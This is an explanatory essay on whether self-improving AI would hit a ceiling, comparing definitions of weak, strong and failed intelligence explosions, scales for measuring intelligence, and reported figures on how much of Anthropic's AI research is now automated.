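# Ceilings on machine intelligence and the weak intelligence explosion

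## Self-improving machines and the idea of a ceiling

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that some later writers have tacitly assumed such a rise would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. It could end much lower. If machine intelligence could rise only to a hundred times the human level, would there still be an explosion?

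The ceiling on self-improvement is the level at which it has to stop. A weak intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that goes far above the human level and then stops at a ceiling, although writers disagree about how fast and how high a rise must be to count as an explosion. Some assessments of AI risk depend on how high the ceiling is, and others on how quickly machines approach it.

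### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

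The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why one machine that is good at designing machines should lead to a series of increasingly intelligent ones. A machine more intelligent than people can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. The second machine is also more intelligent than its designer, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each later machine, as long as every machine does what it is capable of.

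Good's argument explains how an explosion would begin but not where it would end, because it covers only the step from one machine to the next. Good gave a reason to expect a better machine, but no estimate of how much better it would be. The machines' intelligence could rise without limit, or it could rise ever more slowly towards a level that it never passes.

Chalmers called the assumption that decides between these outcomes the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because possible intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the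 one after that, and so on. The gains never stop, but a series that started at the human level would never rise more than about 21% above it.

Good's conclusion can survive a ceiling on machine intelligence unless the ceiling is low. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis needs to hold only for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, provided that those steps add up to intelligence far above the human level.

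### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence to specify what "far above" means. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. If they use a method they can easily improve, they can use better versions of it to go past the human level. Machine learning is such a method, since a better learning algorithm or more training gives a more capable system. Brain emulation, copying a brain in software neuron by neuron, may not be, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on Good's argument. Chalmers cautiously allowed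 decades for each step, but thought "within years" would also be reasonable. He made an exception for what he called defeaters, such as a disaster that sets technology back or a decision to prevent the research.

The comparison with a mouse gives no number, but Chalmers also considered defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, with 100 as an example. On that definition, a ceiling at a hundred times the human level would let machines just reach AI++ and go no further, while a ceiling at twice the human level would stop them at AI+. Chalmers added that the definition requires a scale on which a hundredfold gain amounts to superintelligence. Whether any scale of intelligence supports such multiples is a separate and difficult question.

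### One turn of the cycle

Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Ord uses the term broadly, whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether or not the gains soon taper off. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. No laboratory has such a system, but recursive self-improvement in Ord's broader sense is already happening.

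One turn of the cycle begins with an idea, for example when a researcher suspects that a change to the training data would make the next model better at mathematics. The team writes the code to test it and runs experiments on small models, which cost far less than a full-sized one. The developers then use the ideas that work to train the next large model. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, and in post-training, developers shape its skills and behaviour. Finally, the company deploys the model to customers and to its own staff, who use it to find ideas, write code and run experiments for the model after that.

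Speeding up one of these steps does not speed up the whole cycle by the same amount. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once Claude was producing much more of the company's code, human code review became the new bottleneck.

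### Software, chips and the number of chips

The cycle above improves software, but AI can also contribute to its own progress through hardware. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the way a finished model uses computing power.
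- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. It takes over the research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML now employ people to do.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. This includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

The loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate. Fitting a new technology into chip factories and then building up a stock of the new chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order, starting with software research, then chip design, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own researchers at work to get training data. Much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies,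 and the experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have been slow to arrive.

There are early signs of the chip technology loop too. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed a circuit design that Google has built into the next generation of its AI chip, the TPU.

Each loop could reach its limit independently of the others. In one scenario that researchers at Forethought find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly until AI developers have the equivalent of about a thousand times more computing power, and then progress slows. It speeds up again later, once AI has improved the chips or produced more of them. An observer who saw only the slowdown might mistake it for the final ceiling.

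### Height and pace

A ceiling is a finite level of intelligence that self-improvement cannot pass, whatever the cause. Ord lists several possible causes, including the limits of intelligence itself, the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, and a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely put into words.

A plateau is the period after capability has climbed, when it barely rises any further. Children grow quickly, slow down in their teens and then stay at about the same height for decades. A graph of their height looks like a stretched S. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of such an S-curve, and that an intelligence explosion could easily follow the same pattern.

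Returns diminish when the same effort, or the same gain in intelligence, produces smaller and smaller gains. The first twist of a wet towel wrings out most of the water, and each later twist wrings out less. In AI research, the easy discoveries come first. Diminishing returns can create a ceiling, as in Chalmers's series of halving gains, but they do not have to. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually exceeds any finite amount, provided that the cycle never stops.

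Generation time is how long one cycle of improvement takes. Ord illustrates it with the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Sound leaves the speaker, reaches the microphone and comes out of the speaker again, louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, each cycle takes about a tenth of a second. Some cycles of AI improvement take seconds, as when an agent rewrites the program that supplies it with instructions and tools. Others, such as replacing the most advanced method of printing chips, take decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time limits how fast AI improves, but doesn't determine how intelligent it can eventually become.

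Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so doubling either one doubles effective compute. A laboratory that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously on none of it, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

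Anthropic defines "led" using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4, a person sets a broad goal, the AI does most of the work from beginning to end, and the person supervises and makes the final decisions. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, retells one of Anthropic's examples. A data-processing system breaks down overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, runs the system again and compares the results. Anthropic concedes that the line between leading and collaborating is partly a matter of judgement, so the 26% is a rough figure.

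The automation is uneven across the cycle. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. It is also strong at experiments with a fixed goal. In one standard test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

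People are still better than models at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic chose 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to propose a next step without seeing what came later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the human's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, which is also weakest at deciding what to do.

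The share of work that AI does is a different quantity from how much it speeds work up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed-up. Its central estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

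Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Effective compute grows through more hardware and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the total pace. Cotra works with a range of two to three times. Better software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine. Diminishing returns raise the factor further, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten.

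So far these diminishing returns have not been strong enough to show. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. That is evidence about the next few turns of the cycle, and mostly about tasks with clear right answers. It is weak evidence against a ceiling at a hundred times the human level, because growth far below a ceiling can look just like growth without one.

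## What counts as a strong, a weak or a failed explosion

A weak intelligence explosion stops at a ceiling. A strong one has no ceiling, or none short of the ultimate limits of intelligence. In a failed explosion, AI helps improve AI, but the gains stop before machines get far above the human level.

Chalmers's figures can serve as rough thresholds for these definitions. "Far above" the human level then means at least a hundred times human intelligence, and a "rapid" rise takes decades at most. By that standard, a rise to 150 times the human level in five years, followed by a plateau, is a weak explosion. Chalmers's series in which each gain is half the previous one is a failed explosion, because it never gets far above the human level.

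The ultimate limits of intelligence may be finite. If the best possible machine were only 150 times as intelligent as a person, a rapid rise to that level would be a strong explosion by definition. But the resulting machines would be no more intelligent than those from a weak explosion that stopped at the same level.

### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

These labels are not standard. Most writers say "intelligence explosion" and leave open where it ends. Those who use "weak" and "strong" tend to mean something else, and often apply the words to a "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Futurists have borrowed the word for various turning points in technology.

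*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Ihor Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. A machine 1% more intelligent than people would be enough for the weak singularity, however slowly it got there, whereas a weak explosion requires far more. A strong explosion requires less than the strong singularity, because intelligence could rise past every finite level without becoming infinite on any date. Kendiukhov's mathematics includes an example, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence. Growth is then faster than exponential and has no ceiling, but intelligence never reaches infinity.

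Kendiukhov defines a singularity by growth towards infinity to avoid an argument about thresholds. People who disagree about how much intelligence makes a singularity can agree that such growth will pass whatever level they pick. He illustrates this with a machine that starts at a hundredth of human intelligence. Human engineers bring it to the human level in about ten years. The machine then takes over the engineering, and its intelligence goes to infinity in just over two more years. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits would stop it somewhere, but considers them high enough to ignore. That suits his purpose of estimating when growth takes off, but his model cannot be used to distinguish a weak explosion from a strong one.

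The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, briefly mentions "weak singularities", by which he means sudden upheavals or collapses in a society of software minds. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, comes closer to the idea of a weak explosion. He describes a "mild form of superintelligence" that results from many small improvements to an AI's hardware, learning, code and goals, despite diminishing returns at each level. Turchin thinks non-recursive improvement could produce this, so it might not require an explosion at all.

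Some writers treat the explosion and the singularity as the same thing. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing human intelligence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them, defining the singularity as the end state and the explosion as the process that leads to it, driven by recursive self-improvement. If the singularity means infinite intelligence, a ceiling would rule it out but still allow an explosion. According to the introductory AI safety website AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment now rarely speak of a singularity.

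### How high and how fast

Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. A weak explosion is therefore an explosion in Hutter's sense but not a singularity. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity, but he thinks converting the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one. If engineering problems stopped the process well before that, he would compare the result to a transition like the Industrial Revolution, or to something less spectacular.

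Chalmers also doesn't require intelligence to become infinite. He prefers to use "singularity" for Good's process of machines designing better machines. His hundredfold threshold for superintelligence answers the objection that each machine could be more intelligent than the last without the gains ever adding up to superintelligence. If each generation increases intelligence by a fixed ratio, enough generations will always reach a fixed multiple of human intelligence. At 10% per generation, machines need 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. If each generation doubles intelligence, they need seven.

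*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, sets the target for an explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level (100H to 1,000H). They do not rule out a further rise, but think it lies beyond what people can usefully imagine today. If the whole factor of 1,000 came from faster thinking, a 1,000H machine with a high-school knowledge of physics could arrive at the theory of relativity within a day.

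Loosemore and Goertzel would call even a century-long climb to 1,000H "an explosion of sorts", because the world would be different for the rest of history. They measure the climb from when a laboratory starts using a machine good enough to do AI research, so the years people spend building that machine do not count.

The philosopher David Thorstad sets stricter conditions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In the hypothesis he criticises, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until this growth causes a fundamental break in human history. Machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people then control human destiny.

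"Accelerating" growth can mean that the yearly gain rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. If intelligence doubles every year, each year's gain is larger than the last, but the percentage rate stays the same. Thorstad points out that growth rates usually refer to percentages, and in that sense steady exponential growth does not accelerate. Exponential growth can also be very slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years.

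The choice of definition affects who wins the argument. Reaching 1,000H over a century needs only about 7% growth a year, so someone could share all of Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration and still expect the explosion that Loosemore and Goertzel describe.

### Similar-sounding distinctions

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but much faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the guards and so has plenty of time to find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind is better as well as faster. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

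Vinge's distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman machines is about the kind of mind, so it doesn't match the distinction between weak and strong explosions, which is about where the rise in intelligence stops. A weak explosion could produce strongly superhuman machines if they were better thinkers than people and then stopped improving. The machine that discovers relativity in a day through speed alone is only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. Chalmers would not count it as more intelligent, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. Loosemore and Goertzel count both speed and intelligence.

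Hard and soft takeoff differ in how suddenly superintelligence arrives. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries, and any of these could end at a ceiling.

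The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement should either slow to a halt quickly or accelerate enormously. Steady growth between these extremes would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. A weak explosion is compatible with this argument, because growth could accelerate enormously and stop later.

Progress can also be continuous or discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines discontinuous progress as a sudden jump in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. Early guns were worse than crossbows, but they improved continuously, with each later design somewhat better. Nuclear weapons were discontinuous because a chain reaction does not start until several breakthroughs are combined. Continuous progress can still be extremely fast. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff",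 in which weaker systems speed up progress before more powerful ones arrive. He still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely", according to AISafety.info.

### Height, speed, shape and breadth

Four features of an explosion can vary independently: how high intelligence rises, how fast it rises, what shape the curve has, and how broad a range of abilities it covers. Definitions usually fix some of these and leave the others open. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, concentrates on speed. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, which leaves open how intelligent the machines would eventually become.

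The size of a speedup depends on what it is compared with. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at 100 times the recent pace of AI progress, while a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo includes an AI that speeds up AI research a millionfold. In a comment on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Kokotajlo explained that Forethought compares the future pace with today's, while the millionfold figure is relative to how fast people would make progress at that same future moment without AI. By then the easy ideas would be gone and people without AI would make slow progress, so the same pace could count as a much larger speedup on Kokotajlo's measure.

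Another commenter, OscarD, proposed describing an explosion with a few numbers instead of a single label. These are the date when the transition to AI-driven research begins, how long the transition takes (its suddenness), the height of the plateau in effective compute, and the date of the plateau.

The proposal was a response to Forethought's definition of accelerating progress, in which each advance, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. OscarD objected that the definition does not specify how many advances in a row must be quicker. Any one-off boost makes at least one advance quicker, and physical limits eventually end every acceleration. Progress could also start to slow early and still reach a very high plateau in a short time, which most people would not call slowing down. When progress has a ceiling, the height and date of the plateau are more informative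 than exactly when progress starts to slow.

However, OscarD's plateau starts when progress falls back below its 2025 pace, which was fast. Capability could keep rising for a long time after that, so this plateau may lie well below the ceiling.

Breadth matters because the ability that improves itself may not be the one people care about. Chalmers restated his argument without the word "intelligence" to deal with this. He requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. Programming ability might explode without a similar gain in the ability to make peace, so the same series of machines could go through a strong explosion in programming and a failed one in diplomacy. Ord similarly suggests that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks that have no clear method for grading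 answers.

### Four test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the same events. In the first three cases below, machines start at the human level.

| Case | Hutter | Chalmers | Loosemore and Goertzel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the human level over a century | High enough, but probably too slow | High enough, but slower than he expected | An explosion "of sorts" | Only if growth accelerates |
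| Three times the human level in a week | Probably not high enough | Not high enough | Not high enough | Not high enough |
| A hundred times the human level at a steady exponential rate | Yes, if the rate is high | Yes, at his example threshold | Yes | Borderline |
| Today's curve, ten times faster | Depends on how high it goes | Depends on how high it goes | Depends on how high it goes | Depends on its height and shape |

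A thousandfold rise over a century means that intelligence doubles about every ten years. The machines end up far more intelligent than people, but governments and companies have decades to respond. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that people would have far more time to adapt if the first human-level machine took five years to double its intelligence than if it took two months. The century-long rise is too slow to count as a weak explosion, which must happen within decades at most, although it goes higher than many weak explosions would.

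A threefold rise in intelligence in a week counts as a failed explosion, even though intelligence doubles every four or five days. Only Kendiukhov's definition of a weak singularity covers this case. The rise could still be dangerous, because a laboratory would have very little time to test the new system before it was three times as intelligent as its makers.

A steady exponential rise to a hundred times the human level takes more than 230 years at 2% a year, about 13 years if intelligence doubles every two years, and less than seven months if it doubles every month. Under Thorstad's test, all three are borderline because the percentage growth rate never increases. But the seven-month rise is explosive by any ordinary standard, so the level reached and the total time taken are better tests of an explosion than acceleration.

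The last case comes from Ord. Suppose AI makes progress ten times faster, so that each year brings as much as people doing all the research would have made in a decade. The growth curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth remains exponential. The ceiling also stays at the same height, but if people alone would have taken 80 years to reach it, it now takes eight. Ord uses the example to show that AI research could become dangerously fast without explosive growth. By METR's estimate, the speed-up at Anthropic is still far short of tenfold.

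### Agreement on a ceiling, disagreement on its height

Hardly anyone in this debate expects machines to become infinitely intelligent. Ord is not sure anyone in the field does. Chalmers, Hutter and Kendiukhov all accept that physics imposes limits. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2008 that he did not mean growth would literally reach infinity in finite time.

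A model that predicts infinite growth can still describe part of the growth well. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. As Thorstad points out, the United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He takes this as a warning against assuming that rapid growth will last.

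The height of the ceiling is much more controversial. Chalmers thinks that an explosion might push intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible, and sees little reason to think that people are already close to them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* is more sceptical. It predicts that generative AI will level off well short of superhuman intelligence, and that rapid progress will resume only when developers add capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. The essay also points out that every self-reinforcing process in the Earth's history has reached some limit. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling but a poor reason to expect a low one, because a process can have enormous effects before it reaches its limit, as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb does.

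If intelligence grows fast enough, a high ceiling makes little difference until the end. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad describes, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would remove only the last three days of growth, unless growth began to slow well before reaching the ceiling.

A low ceiling on intelligence would matter much sooner than a high one. Hutter considers the possibility that people are already close to the ceiling. Machines with enormous computing power would then be more intelligent than people, but people could still understand them. He doubts this but says he cannot rule it out.

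## What "a hundred times human intelligence" could mean

There is no agreed way to measure how far people are from a ceiling on intelligence. Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is, so they cannot always agree which of two systems has more of it. The second is that even if they could rank every AI system, they would still have to choose numbers to attach to the ranking. The meaning of "a hundred times" depends entirely on those numbers, but Ord thinks few people recognise this second difficulty.

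Most AI tests measure how many tasks of some kind a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites as a dissenter, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so he would measure capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. On that view, a machine that learned everything a person knows from a hundredth of the experience might count as a hundred times as intelligent, even if it could do nothing that people can't.

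### Why IQ cannot be multiplied

IQ ranks people within a population. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. The scale has no true zero. A score of 0 would be more than six standard deviations below average, not a complete lack of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C (68°F) is not twice as hot as 10°C (50°F).

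A hundred times the average IQ would be 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, fewer than one person in ten billion scores above 200, so probably no one alive has even twice the average IQ.

### Faster minds and more minds

Speed does have a true zero. A mind that ran at a hundred times human speed would do a year's thinking in under four days. But Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, and Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, they interact as before. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, but it also waits longer, in its own time, for the next one. A month-long experiment would take more than eight years of a hundredfold mind's own time. Hutter expects the extra thinking to improve its decisions,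 but there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information.

Another way to multiply intelligence is to add minds. Many economic models assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to some power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. λ can be below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers produce a hundred times the output. If λ is 1/2, they produce only ten times as much, and a hundredfold increase in output would take 10,000 times as many researchers. Hutter also doubts that larger groups reliably make more intelligent decisions. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it is not obvious that intelligence keeps rising as a group grows.

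Effective compute can also be multiplied. In the models Ord reviews, it represents the amount of AI labour, so a hundredfold rise is like hiring a hundred times as many AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" because no individual worker becomes more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since the workers could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent.

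### Odds of winning

Ability can also be measured by the results of games. The Bradley-Terry statistical model assigns each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player a hundred times as strong as an opponent has odds of 100 to 1 and wins about 99% of the games between them.

Elo ratings, which chess players and AI researchers use, measure this strength on a logarithmic scale. Every tenfold increase in the odds adds 400 points, so odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a lead of 800 points. A player rated 2,000 is a hundred times as strong as one rated 1,200, although the first rating is only 1.67 times the second.

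Ord uses chess to show that how we describe progress can depend on the scale we use. Some papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, because their Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by strength. It is unclear which description is better.

The odds also depend on what counts as a contest. A player who wins 60% of single games has odds of 1.5 to 1 in each game. The same player would win a 131-game match about 99% of the time, which gives odds close to 100 to 1.

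### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures AI in units of human working time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

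On this scale, AI has already improved far more than a hundredfold. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as 5,400 times "harder". Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in two years, from one week of work to about two years of it.

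Equal multiples of the time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale cannot be used to calculate multiples instead, because its zero and unit are arbitrary.

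The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found that other reasonable choices of curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

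The choice of tasks can make a much larger difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data on how AI performs in research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR horizons he infers from a broader index of capability are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Changing only the tasks could therefore add or remove much of a model's hundredfold advantage.

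METR updated its time horizon measure in November 2026 to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continues on tasks that a computer can check, but models are weaker where the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

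### A scale with a maximum

Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected performance in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

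The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It would make the best decision in any situation but would need infinite computing power. Real machines can approach AIXI's score without reaching it.

The Legg-Hutter scale has a maximum of 1, so something could be a hundred times as intelligent as a person only if people score below 0.01. If the human score were 0.5, even AIXI would be at most twice as intelligent, while a score of 0.001 could leave room for an almost thousandfold increase. Nobody knows the human score, although Hutter suspects that it is well below the maximum.

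Hutter considers replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I), which has no upper limit because it rises towards infinity as I approaches 1. Suppose that a person scores 0.5 and a machine 0.995. Their new scores are 2 and 200. The machine is almost twice as intelligent as the person on the original scale and a hundred times as intelligent on the new one, even though both scales rank all agents in the same order.

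Hutter applies the formula to an imaginary chess program whose score rises steadily and reaches 1 on a certain date. On the new scale, the program becomes infinitely intelligent on that date. He doubts that this would be a real explosion, because an extra 0.001 on the original scale seems like a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. But in a society of nearly perfect agents, the one very slightly ahead might win every conflict, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

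### Infinities that come from the scale

If a machine gets a fraction I of its tasks right and its mistakes are independent of one another, Hutter's formula, 1/(1 − I), also gives the average number of tasks up to and including its first mistake. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99%, an increase of about one percentage point, raises that average a hundredfold, from 100 tasks to 10,000.

Ord makes the same comparison with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. If a system's accuracy reaches 100% on some date, its mean time between failures becomes infinite on that date. The infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

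Ord borrows two terms from physics to explain the difference. A coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes from how something is measured, and an essential singularity is one that no change of measure can remove. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon, the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of his coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed the coordinates.

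The METR time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would only show that a system is perfectly reliable at tasks of the kinds tested, however long. Such a system could still be worse than people at learning from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

A ceiling can likewise be an artefact of the measure. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but mean time between failures has no upper limit. Someone who measured only accuracy would report a ceiling that someone who measured only time between failures might not find.

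### What survives a change of scale

Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. For example, a measure is similar to its logarithm, but accuracy is not similar to mean time between failures. If growth is singular on one measure, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date, it is singular on all similar measures. But growth can be faster than exponential on one measure and not on a similar one, because a quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm grows much more slowly.

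The table shows what happens to some common claims if someone replaces a scale with its logarithm, or a score I between 0 and 1 with Hutter's 1/(1 − I).

| Claim | Logarithm | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| One machine is more intelligent than another | Survives | Survives |
| Machines pass the human level on a certain date | Survives | Survives |
| Scores never pass some finite level | Survives | Survives only if that level is below 1 |
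| Scores reach infinity on a certain date | Survives | The formula can create this |
| Growth is faster than exponential | Can change | Can change |
| Each gain is smaller than the last | Can change | Can change |
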